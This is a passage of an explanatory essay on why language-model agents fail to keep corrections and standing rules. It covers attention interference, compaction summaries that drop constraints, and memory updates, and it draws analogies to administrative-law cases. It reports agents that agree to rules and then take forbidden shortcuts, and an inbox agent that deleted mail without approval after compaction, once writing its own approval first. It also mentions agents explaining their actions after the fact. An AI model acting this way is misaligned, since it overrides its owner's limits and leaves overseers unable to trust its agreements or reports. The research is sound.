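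In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models several updates to one fact, such as a user's diet, and asked for the current value. Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, of which 331 were earlier values of the same fact. It made almost no errors on equally long prompts without repeated updates, so the old values caused the errors and length only made the problem worse. In a related test with conversations about preferences, the model's internal state contained the correct value even when the model answered with an old one. A simple classifier reading that state gave the correct value an average probability of about 85% in those cases.

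When Qwen failed, its attention favoured the old values more than when it succeeded. To test whether attention was a cause, the researchers intervened in Pythia-160M, a very small model. Disabling the attention units that promoted old values corrected 38% of the errors, compared with 9% for randomly chosen units. Repairing how the model processed the update itself fixed 93% of the failures when the question followed immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came before the question. A model that registers a change correctly when it arrives may therefore still fail to apply it in a later answer.

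So one version of the attention explanation has causal support, though only for recalling facts and mostly in small models. In that version, outdated information competes with current information about the same thing. This suggests that thirty old refunds would interfere with the refund agent's corrected policy more than thirty pages of unrelated chat would.

Stronger models do much better. Guo and colleagues tested four reasoning models on purchasing and scheduling problems with revised constraints. The models chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and the remaining answers were invalid, missing or cut off. But strong models still fail when the history is complicated enough. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol had to identify the current state after a log of 2,048 interdependent operations, which is much harder than remembering one refund rule. It succeeded in 9 of 40 cases, although it answered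 all 40 correctly when given the final state directly.

### The pressure of the immediate task

Pressure to finish a task may lead an agent to break a rule it has agreed to, for example when a customer is waiting or a test is failing and a forbidden action would finish the job. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes coding agents that dropped a user's constraints to reach a visible result, such as a program that compiles. These are observations of real failures, not experiments, so they can't establish that the pressure caused the lapses.

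In Shin's experiments, removing the batch tool raised compliance with the file-reading instruction from 0% to 75%. This shows that the available shortcut mattered, although an agent without a batch tool has few ways left to break the rule. The shortcut can't be the only cause, because agents skipped masking personal data 96% of the time even though that task had no batch tool.

The wording of the request mattered just as much. Claude Sonnet 4's compliance rose from 0% to 100% when the request included "do NOT batch read". It rose by the same amount when the request mentioned that the deadline was tomorrow, although a deadline should, if anything, have favoured the shortcut. GPT-4o's compliance rose to 48% with the deadline and stayed at 0% with the explicit ban. The 0% result therefore depends partly on how the request was phrased. A single correcting prompt restored compliance in all 30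 sessions where Shin tried it, so the models could follow the procedure, but this does not show how long the correction would last.

A model can have the relevant information and act against it even without pressure. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it. Over 3,194 decisions, the researchers estimated how much value each action lost compared with the best one, given what the model's internal state showed about its situation. The average loss, in arbitrary units, was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned.

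When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed the inserted reasoning. Editing the model's internal state directly had much less effect. Text written just before an action therefore strongly influences that action, but the agent's acknowledgement of a correction forty customers earlier lacks that influence.

### When words and actions shift separately

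Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured what models said and did before and after a long interaction. They measured behaviour with tasks in which each available action implied a view, such as choosing plastic or reusable utensils. After debates about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour changed more often than its stated position, in 40.0% of cases compared with 24.9%.

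When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, the second model's stated views shifted early, while its behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. If corrections work the same way, an agent will state the corrected policy before it reliably follows it.

It is quite uncertain whether these results apply to corrections, because the opinions were ones that another model argued against, whereas a correction is an instruction from someone entitled to give it. The percentages are totals, so they don't show whether the same questions changed in both measures. Some of the change in behaviour may also be ordinary variation between runs. For example, after GPT-5 did some web research, its stated political views changed in 1.7% of cases, but its behaviour changed in 9.9%.

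### Is the agreement insincere?

Shin calls this pattern "False Compliance Sycophancy", in which the model agrees in words and then quietly takes a shortcut. In ordinary speech, an agreement is insincere if the speaker does not mean to keep it. To show that a model's agreement was insincere, an experimenter would have to find something in its internal state, at the moment of agreement, that predicted it would break the rule and was absent in cases where it went on to comply. None of these experiments looked for this. The causes they did find, such as an available shortcut or a history of contrary examples, could lead a model to break its agreement whether or not the agreement was sincere.

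Some evidence also fits poorly with the idea that agents break commitments in bad faith. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tracked agents' promises to send each other money or goods in a simulated market. Agents kept 56.9% of the promises in emails labelled misaligned, but 31.5% of those in neutral emails. If most broken promises came from an intention to deceive, we would expect agents to keep the promises in neutral emails more often than those in misaligned ones.

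Changing course is not always a fault. In *CivBench* (2026), agents playing the strategy game Civilization VI often failed to carry out their stated plans within ten turns, but the measure cannot distinguish poor follow-through from sensible replanning.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises an agent could never have kept from feasible promises it later breaks. If the refund agent has no stored memory, its promise to remember the rule next week is false from the start. It may make that promise only because nothing in its context explains how the harness works. The owner can fix this by giving the agent a memory, or at least by telling it that it has none.

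Calling the agreement insincere rightly warns owners not to rely on it, but it will probably also lead them to ask for a firmer promise, which is the wrong fix. The agents in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* already averaged at least 4.9 out of 5 for commitment, which left little room for a firmer promise.

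## What happens to a correction when the history is summarised or the session ends?

After forty customers, the refund agent's context still contains the owner's correction. By the two-hundredth, the conversation no longer fits in the context window, so the harness summarises it. From then on, the correction affects the agent only if the summary includes it or the harness loads it from somewhere else.

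### How compaction works

The harness starts compaction when the history reaches a set share of the context window. If L is the size of the window in tokens and α is that share, the trigger is

length of history ≥ α × L

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual value of α at 90% to 95%. The harness then sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, with an instruction to summarise it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduce two such instructions. Anthropic's default is to write a summary that provides continuity and includes "the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention the user's rules. OpenClaw's version has fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences.

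Once the history has been summarised, the model continues from the summary. In tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the histories themselves. They were hardly longer than summaries of 10,000-token histories, so as a job goes on, a summary of a few hundred words has to cover more and more text.

Summaries tend to leave out rules about how to do the job. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the rules only to continue correctly. If the summary records that the agent is clearing out an inbox and has reached message 200, the agent can continue without the rule "ask first". This explanation is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with what summaries leave out.

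### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated Summer Yue's inbox incident in an experiment. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 460 emails and a set of mail tools, and asked it to suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the context once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

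The researchers ran 20 sessions up to the point of compaction and continued each with five different phrases, giving 100 continuations. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted mail in 30 of the 100 continuations. When the user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, agents still deleted mail in 13.

Agents deleted mail in two of the 25 continuations (8%) where the summary had kept the constraint, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary lacked it. These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 summaries, five of which kept the constraint. The zero rate before compaction also comes from 20 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

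Repeating the constraint may not be enough to bring deletions back to zero because a reminder leaves the rest of the summary unchanged. In the session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

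The experiment makes Yue's explanation of the first deletions more plausible, because an agent that had been following the same instruction stopped following it after compaction.

### How much survives

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint. It governs how the agent does a task, and it stays in force until its scope ends or the user changes or withdraws it. A correction that sets a policy is a side constraint that arrives partway through the work.

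The researchers wrote 15 such constraints, such as showing the user a message before sending it, or using metric units. They inserted each one at the start of three kinds of long history and tried eight ways of compacting them. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted history still stated the constraint, and its judgments matched a human's on all 50 examples the researchers checked. On average, 17% of the constraints survived.

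That average mixes very different methods. Two of the eight don't ask a model for a summary (one keeps the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens), and they kept almost none of the constraints. Open models that wrote summaries kept about 9%, while GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model, kept about 50%. GPT-5.4-mini's histories were also longer, at about 220,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of constraints that two of the models kept with each prompt.

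| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

OpenClaw's heading for constraints probably helps in tool use and research, but it isn't enough in chat. The chat histories are unusually hard because each 100,000-token history joins about 128 separate conversations. It is somewhat understandable for a summariser to treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired, even though the instruction began "For the rest of this session".

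Compaction also lost most of the 126 constraints that people had written in real software tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. But when the researchers gave a model two possible actions after compaction, it chose the compliant one at least 80% of the time, even with a method that had kept under 1% of the constraints. Many of these constraints presumably required what the model would have done anyway. A correction is different, because the owner issues it after the agent has done something other than what the owner wanted.

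### Length, position and repetition

For tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%, and it fell as the histories grew. Retention also depended on where a constraint appeared. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of constraints at the start of a 100,000-token history were retained, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% at the end.

Wang and colleagues think this is because the instruction to summarise comes after the history, so later constraints are closer to it. If so, halving the history should help early constraints most. When they halved it, retention rose by 23 points for constraints at the start, 13 for those in the middle and one for those at the end.

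Repeating a constraint improved retention, mostly over the first ten repetitions, and the benefit levelled off at around thirty. Wording had a smaller effect. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, calling the constraint important raised retention from 9% to 22%, and adding that it applied for the rest of the session raised it to 24%, so an owner who emphasises a correction will still probably lose it.

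### Effective retention

To measure behaviour as well as text, Wang and colleagues define effective retention (ER) as

ER = (c_compacted − c_without) / (c_restated − c_without)

Here c is the share of test questions on which the model chose the compliant option. The three conditions are a compacted history, a full history that never contained the constraint (c_without), and a compacted history with the constraint restated just before the question. Subtracting c_without corrects for compliance by luck or habit, which happens about half the time when a model chooses between two options. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt on tool-use histories, the three values were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so ER was about 0.28.

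An ER of 1 is a stricter standard than lossless compaction, although Wang and colleagues describe it as lossless. When the model had the full history with the constraint in its original place, it complied 65.1% of the time, which would be an ER of about 0.36. Most of the shortfall in this test therefore came from the constraint being at the start of a very long text, and compaction added only slightly to it.

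Compaction weakened constraints far more when the model had to choose its own actions with real tool definitions. On six constraints that could be checked from the response alone, the model complied 73.4% of the time with the full history and 31.8% after compaction. Without the constraint, it complied 27.8% of the time, so compaction removed nearly all of the constraint's effect. Restating the constraint after the summary raised compliance to 99.7%.

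### Storing constraints apart from the summary

Telling the model more explicitly to keep constraints helps only partly. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint, retention in chat rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another.

Their better solution is an extractor, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) that reads each user message as it arrives. It also receives the agent's previous message, so it can interpret phrases like "do that going forward", and the constraints it has already found, so it doesn't list them twice. For each new constraint, it records a one-sentence version and the user's words that support it. The harness keeps this list outside the conversation and adds it after the summary at each compaction.

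The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Part of that gain probably comes from the list's position near the end of the context, where a constraint has more effect even if it was never lost.

The test was fairly easy for the extractor, because the constraints were explicitly worded to apply for the rest of the session. The extractor is instructed to ignore one-off corrections and discard uncertain cases, so it might well leave out "You shouldn't have refunded that", which could be either a complaint about one order or a new policy. It also doesn't distinguish the owner's messages from the customers', and it only adds to its list, so superseded rules stay there. A full rule registry has to handle all of these problems.

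### Why benchmarks miss the loss

Salle and colleagues studied stronger models doing real work in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild a program given only a version it can run. The first message sets three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation that derives from the original or wraps it. OpenCode explicitly prompts the model to include constraints that should persist when it summarises the history.

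Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule doesn't come back unless someone restates it. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they produced most of the later summaries, which probably explains some of the rise.

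Little of this showed up in task scores. When Salle and colleagues lowered the compaction threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000, GPT-5.4 went from about two compactions per run to fifteen, but its scores stayed much the same, as did those of Claude Opus 4.6. Only GPT-5.3-Codex's scores clearly fell, from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers.

Salle and colleagues explain this by saying that a benchmark usually has one fixed goal, and the agent's progress is in files it can reread. The rules exist only in the conversation, and the score usually doesn't depend on them. When the researchers scored every run that broke a rule as zero, results did get worse with more compactions, from 0.03 below the task average with no compactions to 0.28 below with 32 or more. But longer runs also give the agent more chances to break a rule, so compaction may not be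 the cause.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, provide separate evidence that files make up for a poor summary. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted it partway, and had one of twelve recent models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. With only as many further actions as the original run had needed, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Coding tasks were easier to resume late than early (86.1% compared with 64.0%) because much of the work was in files by then, while search tasks were harder to resume late (34.6% compared with 52.9% early) because the evidence was only in the conversation. The benchmark passes on the original instructions word for word, so it wouldn't detect the loss of a rule in the first message.

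Like the search evidence, a correction typed into a chat has no copy in the agent's working files. The refund agent is worse off because the payment system still lists its old refunds. After compaction, the agent could look up thirty refunds for opened games and find no record of the owner's objection.

Real sessions show the same bias with smaller losses. Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that were still in force at the time of compaction in 44 SWE-chat sessions. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. For a current coding agent, these figures are probably a better guide than the 17% from Wang and colleagues, whose histories were mostly artificial and whose summarisers were mostly weaker models. But corrections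 are often about how to work or what to avoid, and a single compaction lost more than a third of such instructions.

### Do lost rules lead to breaches?

Salle and colleagues checked whether agents broke a rule more often once it was missing from the summary. For ProgramBench, they used only runs with no breach before the first compaction, and looked at each rule in the period after each summary. Agents broke rules missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and rules still in it in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the SWE-chat sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). The breach rate was higher for dropped rules in both datasets, as expected, but chance could easily have produced these differences.

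Some breaches can't be due to compaction. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction. The 19% breach rate for constraints that the summary had kept is also high, which suggests that the access–compliance gap persists in ordinary work.

The inbox experiment found a much larger difference, 37% compared with 8%. This is probably because a missing rule matters only if the agent has a reason to do what the rule forbids. An agent can often write a program without going online. The inbox agent had just listed mail to delete, and at least one summary described deleting as its job. The refund agent is in a similar position because customers keep asking for what the owner prohibited.

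### What a new session loads

A correction carries over to a new session only if it is in a file that the harness loads. The harness may also reload some of these files after a compaction. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes what happens to each kind of instruction in Claude Code. The table is based on the May 2026 version, and the November version describes rules tied to particular files in the same way.

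| Where the instruction is | After compaction |
|---|---|
| Typed into the conversation | Survives only if the summary includes it |
| Main project instruction file (CLAUDE.md), or a general rule file | Reloaded from disk |
| Claude's own notes | Reloaded from disk, up to the usual size limit |
| A rule tied to certain files, or an instruction file in a subfolder | Lost until Claude opens a matching file again |
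| A skill (instructions for a particular kind of task) that Claude has used | Reloaded up to a size limit, with the oldest dropped first |
| A hook | Unaffected, because the harness runs it as code |

A rule that must survive compaction belongs in the main project file, as Anthropic advises. Tying a rule to particular files saves space, but the rule can then disappear partway through a job.

When Claude Code hands part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window, a correction may never reach the subagent, even if the main agent is following it perfectly. According to the May account, a subagent normally loads the project's instruction file but receives neither the conversation nor the main agent's notes. Two built-in types of subagent don't load the instruction file either.

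Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also limits the size of its standing instructions, which it reads from files named AGENTS.md. By default, it stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

Someone still has to write the correction down. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to the project file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user retypes a correction from the previous session. That is sensible for code formatting, where a repeated mistake does little harm, but for refunds the owner would do better to save the rule after the first mistake.

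### When an update goes wrong

Some agents rewrite their memory after every step instead of waiting for the context to fill up. Each version then depends on the one before:

new memory = f(task, old memory, last action, new observation)

When the old memory contains a false statement, the agent therefore writes the new memory from both that statement and the evidence against it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train models to update their memory, follows two false statements through one run of a simulated science task. According to its memory, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next update corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot.

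Later, the recorded location became wrong again, although the agent hadn't moved. The claim about the pot stayed in memory through several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and finally disappeared. The memory never recorded that the pot was empty.

Choi and colleagues chose this run after the fact, and the agent used a small, three-billion-parameter model, so the example shows that such errors can happen but not how often. It also concerns facts about the world rather than instructions, but the same errors could affect a correction with several parts. Suppose the refund agent's memory says "refund opened software as a courtesy; no need to involve the owner". After Monday's correction, an update might change the first half and keep the second, leaving an agent that refuses customers with faulty discs without ever asking the owner. A later update might restore the courtesy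 refunds.

The old rule might also disappear, as the claim about the pot did. An owner who searched the memory for the courtesy refund would find nothing and might conclude that the correction had worked. But an agent with no rule about opened software falls back on its default behaviour, which on Monday was to refund the customer.

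## What does administrative law require of a body that makes and changes its own rules?

Public agencies sometimes change a rule without anyone deciding to, and sometimes apply a different rule from the one they acknowledged. A language model agent does the first when it loses a correction in a summary, and the second when it reads the correction and ignores it.

In the United States, Congress gives agencies power over particular fields, such as broadcasting or labour relations. *Administrative Change* (Kozel and Pojanowski, 2011) describes three ways agencies make and change rules. They issue regulations, usually after inviting public comment, and these bind everyone, including the agency. They decide individual cases, and those decisions can guide later ones. They also publish guidance, which isn't formally binding but which companies often follow to avoid trouble. The owner's message about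 opened games resembles both a regulation and a case decision, since she was reacting to one order and making a rule for later ones.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In this narrow review, a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and explained its decision, and it may not substitute its own view of the best policy. Someone reading an agent's log can likewise judge the agent's conduct without deciding whether the refund rule is a good one.

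We can draw six tests from the cases, but no court has listed them together or applied them to a language model. Two of the tests rest partly on British decisions.

| Test | What to look for in the agent's record |
|---|---|
| The announced rule is the applied rule | Actions that match the rule as the owner wrote it |
| Like cases are treated alike | The same outcome where cases differ only in irrelevant ways |
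| Departures are open and reasoned | A statement that the agent is departing from the rule, and why |
| Rules are written and findable | The text of every rule the agent relied on, where the owner can read it |
| Exceptions can be heard | A response to new facts that does more than repeat the rule |
| Reasons are given at the time | A reason that the agent recorded before it acted |

### The announced rule is the applied rule

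Mack Trucks sold its branch in Allentown, Pennsylvania, in December 1990, and the new owners hired 32 of its 45 employees. A union had represented the old workforce, so the National Labor Relations Board, which regulates dealings between employers and unions, presumed that most of the new workforce still supported it. The new company could poll its workers about the union only if it had a "good-faith reasonable doubt" about that support. It had reliable information that seven of the 32 did not support the union, and a member of the union's own bargaining committee had told a manager that the union would lose a vote. The company held a secret ballot, and the union lost by 19 to 13. The Board ruled that the poll was unlawful because the company had lacked a reasonable doubt.

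In *Allentown Mack Sales & Service, Inc. v. NLRB* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that finding by five votes to four. With seven opponents already known, the union needed 17 of the other 25 workers for a majority, and anyone would have doubted that it had them. The company argued that the Board had quietly replaced its doubt test with a head count. Justice Scalia's majority opinion did not decide whether it had, because the answer would have made no difference. The Board could have openly adopted a stricter test, but it could not apply one while keeping the wording of the old test, even if it did so consistently.

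Scalia's reasons were largely practical. The Board's own judges, who hear cases first, would not know which test to use in the next case, and a reviewing court could not tell whether the Board had changed its standard or misjudged the evidence. The shop owner has the same problems if her agent refunds opened games whenever a customer threatens a bad review. Even if the agent does this every time, so that anyone who has studied its behaviour can predict it, an owner who has read only the rule will predict wrongly, and a second agent working from the same file may behave differently.

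The Board required an "objective" reasonable doubt. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that hundreds of the Board's decisions had given such words a technical meaning, and that the majority had replaced it with a dictionary definition of "doubt". So people have to settle what a rule means before they can say that an agent has departed from it, and in the shop that meaning depends on how the owner uses the words.

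Officials must also follow their own regulations while these remain in force. Joseph Accardi, who had entered the United States without inspection in 1932, admitted that the government could deport him but asked it to suspend the deportation. The Attorney General had delegated the power to do this, by regulation, to a Board of Immigration Appeals that was supposed to use its own judgement. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had then circulated a confidential list of a hundred "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, and that the list included him.

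In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five to four that Accardi should have a new hearing before the Board of Immigration Appeals if he could prove that the Attorney General had dictated its decision. The Attorney General appointed the Board's members and could dismiss them at will, but he could not dictate their decisions while a regulation required them to use their own judgment. The trial court then found that the members had decided for themselves, and the Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1955. The Court later applied the same principle, that an agency must follow its own regulations while they are in force, to an employee dismissed on loyalty or security grounds. It set aside the dismissal because the department's regulations required the Secretary of State to consider the complete file, and he had not done so.

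### Like cases are treated alike

Railroads used to stop grain cars on the way to market so that inspectors could sample the grain, at no charge beyond the ordinary freight rate. When the railroads proposed a separate charge for these stops, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated rail freight, already had a settled rule that a railroad could not split a service off from the ordinary rate unless it showed that the total charge would still be reasonable. The Commission approved the new charge without requiring that showing. It explained that the railroads could never have made the showing for the thousands of rates involved, and it had found that the stops kept several thousand cars out of use.

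In *Atchison v. Wichita Board of Trade* (1973), a majority of the justices sent the case back to the Interstate Commerce Commission. Justice Marshall, writing for four of them, accepted that an agency may abandon a settled rule, narrow it, or make an exception for an unusual case, but said it must clearly explain why. The Commission had explained why shippers, not railroads, should have to raise the question of whether a particular rate was too high, but not why shippers should also have to prove it, when Congress had put the burden of proof for new rates on the railroads.

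The Commission had also tried to distinguish its earlier decisions by pointing to differences in the facts. Marshall replied that such differences matter only if some policy makes them relevant. Any two refund requests differ in some way. If the agent refunds one opened game but refuses another because the second customer paid by card, it is relying on a difference that has nothing to do with why the owner made the rule. A disc that arrived scratched would be a relevant difference, because the owner asked to hear about faults.

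An experimenter can test this with pairs of cases. The agent should treat the two cases alike if they differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the customer's tone, but differently if the rule makes the detail relevant. To write the pairs, the experimenter needs to know the rule's purpose, which a bare instruction often leaves out.

The test also needs a cut-off date, so that it compares only cases decided after the rule changed. Without one, an agent that refunded thirty opened games before Monday's correction would be treating like cases alike if it refunded the thirty-first. Even refunds that the agent made after the correction, in breach of the rule, would not justify another. In *Allentown Mack*, the Labor Board lost despite its long record of similar decisions.

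### Departures are open and reasoned

The classic statement of this requirement comes from *Greater Boston Television Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1970), a dispute over a television licence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had awarded Channel 5 in Boston to a new company instead of WHDH, which had been running the station under temporary authorisation. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, upheld the decision. It held that an agency may change course if it gives a reasoned analysis showing that it is deliberately changing its earlier policy, not casually ignoring it. A language model agent that loses a rule in compaction fails this test because nobody decided to change the rule.

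*FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009) concerned how fully an agency must explain a deliberate change of policy. For almost thirty years, broadcasters had understood that the FCC would not act against a single passing swear word. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, the FCC announced that one word could be enough. It declared that any contrary earlier rulings were "no longer good law". It imposed no penalty because the broadcaster had lacked notice. It then found two earlier Fox broadcasts indecent, again without a penalty. An appeals court said the FCC had to explain why its original reasons no longer held, but the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that it did not.

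The Court held that an agency changing its position must ordinarily show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy. It doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

For the refund agent, one line in the log would usually be enough, such as "Refunding despite the no-refund rule because the owner approved this order at 10:14." The agent would need to give a fuller explanation if it contradicted its own records, such as a note that the disc had arrived intact, or if a customer had acted on its earlier answer, perhaps by paying to post the game back.

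It can be hard to prove that an agency changed its position. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), two companies had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell e-cigarette liquids in dessert, candy and fruit flavours. Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the FDA refused and an appeals court accused it of a "regulatory switcheroo". The companies said that they had followed the agency's guidance, but that it refused them under new requirements.

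The Supreme Court asked whether the FDA had changed its position and, if so, whether it had acknowledged the change and given good reasons. The companies lost unanimously on three points, concerning scientific studies, comparisons with tobacco-flavoured products and the type of device. They lost mainly because the FDA's long, hedged guidance had committed it to very little. Owners face a similar problem when an agent replies "I'll be more careful with refunds", because no one could later show that it had broken that promise.

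The FDA did worse on marketing plans, which it had called "critical" to an application and then did not evaluate, "for the sake of efficiency". Before the Supreme Court, it no longer contested that this was an error but argued that the error was harmless, since it had rejected applications from other companies with similar plans. The Court sent that question back to the appeals court. Shin's agents behaved much like the FDA when they agreed to read fifty files individually and then processed them in a batch.

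An agency can seem to depart from its own rule when it is only reading the rule narrowly. When the U.S. immigration service decided whether to let a deportable person stay, its settled policy was to disregard any fraud the person had used to enter the country. Yueh-Shaio Yang had entered by an elaborate fraud and later used another to seek citizenship, and the service refused to let him stay. In *INS v. Yueh-Shaio Yang* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the refusal. No statute required the service to adopt the policy, but the Court still considered whether the service had arbitrarily disregarded it. The Court concluded that the service had taken a narrow view of what counted as "entry fraud", and that it could rationally distinguish a pattern of fraud from one isolated lie.

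The refund agent needs some of this freedom, because it has to decide whether an activated download counts as opened software. But it could also use that freedom to interpret the rule so that it has no effect. Kozel and Pojanowski would have courts defer to an agency that changes its policy because of new evidence or new priorities, but not to one that announces a new meaning for an unchanged text. The agent has no policies of its own to change, so if it treats activated downloads as opened on Monday and as unopened on Tuesday under the same rule, the owner should check the change closely.

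### Rules are written and findable

Between 2006 and 2008, the British Home Office's published policy presumed that foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences would go free while officials considered deporting them, but officials followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held by a majority that this made the claimants' detention unlawful. Lord Dyson reasoned that people need to know the policy actually in force so that they can argue their case under it. The claimants received only nominal damages, because officials could and would have detained them even under the published policy.

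Section 552(a) of Title 5 of the US Code requires federal agencies to publish their general rules, and to make their final decisions, policy statements and many staff manuals available with an index. An agency generally cannot use an unpublished policy or precedent against someone who had no notice of it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies that use precedents identify them clearly, publish them, and tell readers when a later decision has overruled one (Recommendation 2022-4).

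In the shop, the owner has the greatest need to find the rules. After Monday's correction, the agent might have written itself a note, "owner dislikes refunds", which it now applies to customers with sealed games. This is a secret policy much like the Home Office's, even though nobody tried to hide it. The harness could, by analogy with section 552(a), prevent the agent from refusing a refund under any rule missing from the file the owner reviews.

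The analogy doesn't require the owner to show customers everything. She may have good reasons to keep her fraud checks private, and the statute applies to federal agencies, not shops.

### Exceptions can be heard

The British government once gave grants to companies that bought new equipment, but the ministry in charge had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, reported in 1971, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the ministry's refusal. Lord Reid held that a body with discretion may adopt a firm rule as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, as the ministry had done.

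In *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), a Chicago station allowed to broadcast only by day had asked the FCC for a waiver to broadcast at night as well, proposing a directional antenna to limit interference. The D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had refused without seriously engaging with the station's argument, and sent the case back. It held that an agency must take a "hard look" at a substantial request for an exception, and added that having a way to grant exceptions lets an agency apply the rule more strictly in ordinary cases. The FCC refused again with better reasons, and the court upheld the refusal in 1972.

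Both applicants therefore got a hearing but no exception, and this test guarantees only the hearing. In the shop, the owner's rule provides for a hearing because it tells the agent to ask her about faulty software, so an agent that refuses the customer with the scratched disc without asking her fails the test. If a rule has no such clause, the agent can still pass by telling the owner the unusual facts and waiting for her answer.

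### Reasons are given at the time

While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought some of its shares. The SEC refused to let them convert these shares on the same terms as other shareholders because, it said, courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to deal in this way. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such rule. The SEC's lawyers defended the order on other grounds, but the Court would consider only the grounds on which the SEC itself had acted.

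The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience with reorganisations. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. The SEC had therefore always had the power to reach this result, and its first decision failed only because of the reasons it gave. An agent may likewise refund the right customer for a bad reason, and the owner will want to know because the same reason may later produce a wrong refund.

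Agents are especially likely to explain their actions after the fact, as Yue's agent did after deleting her mail. The appeals court in *White Lion* disregarded such an explanation from the FDA's lawyers, who said the agency had at least reviewed summaries of the marketing plans. A harness can avoid the problem by making the payment tool require a written reason before issuing a refund.

### Who may change the rule?

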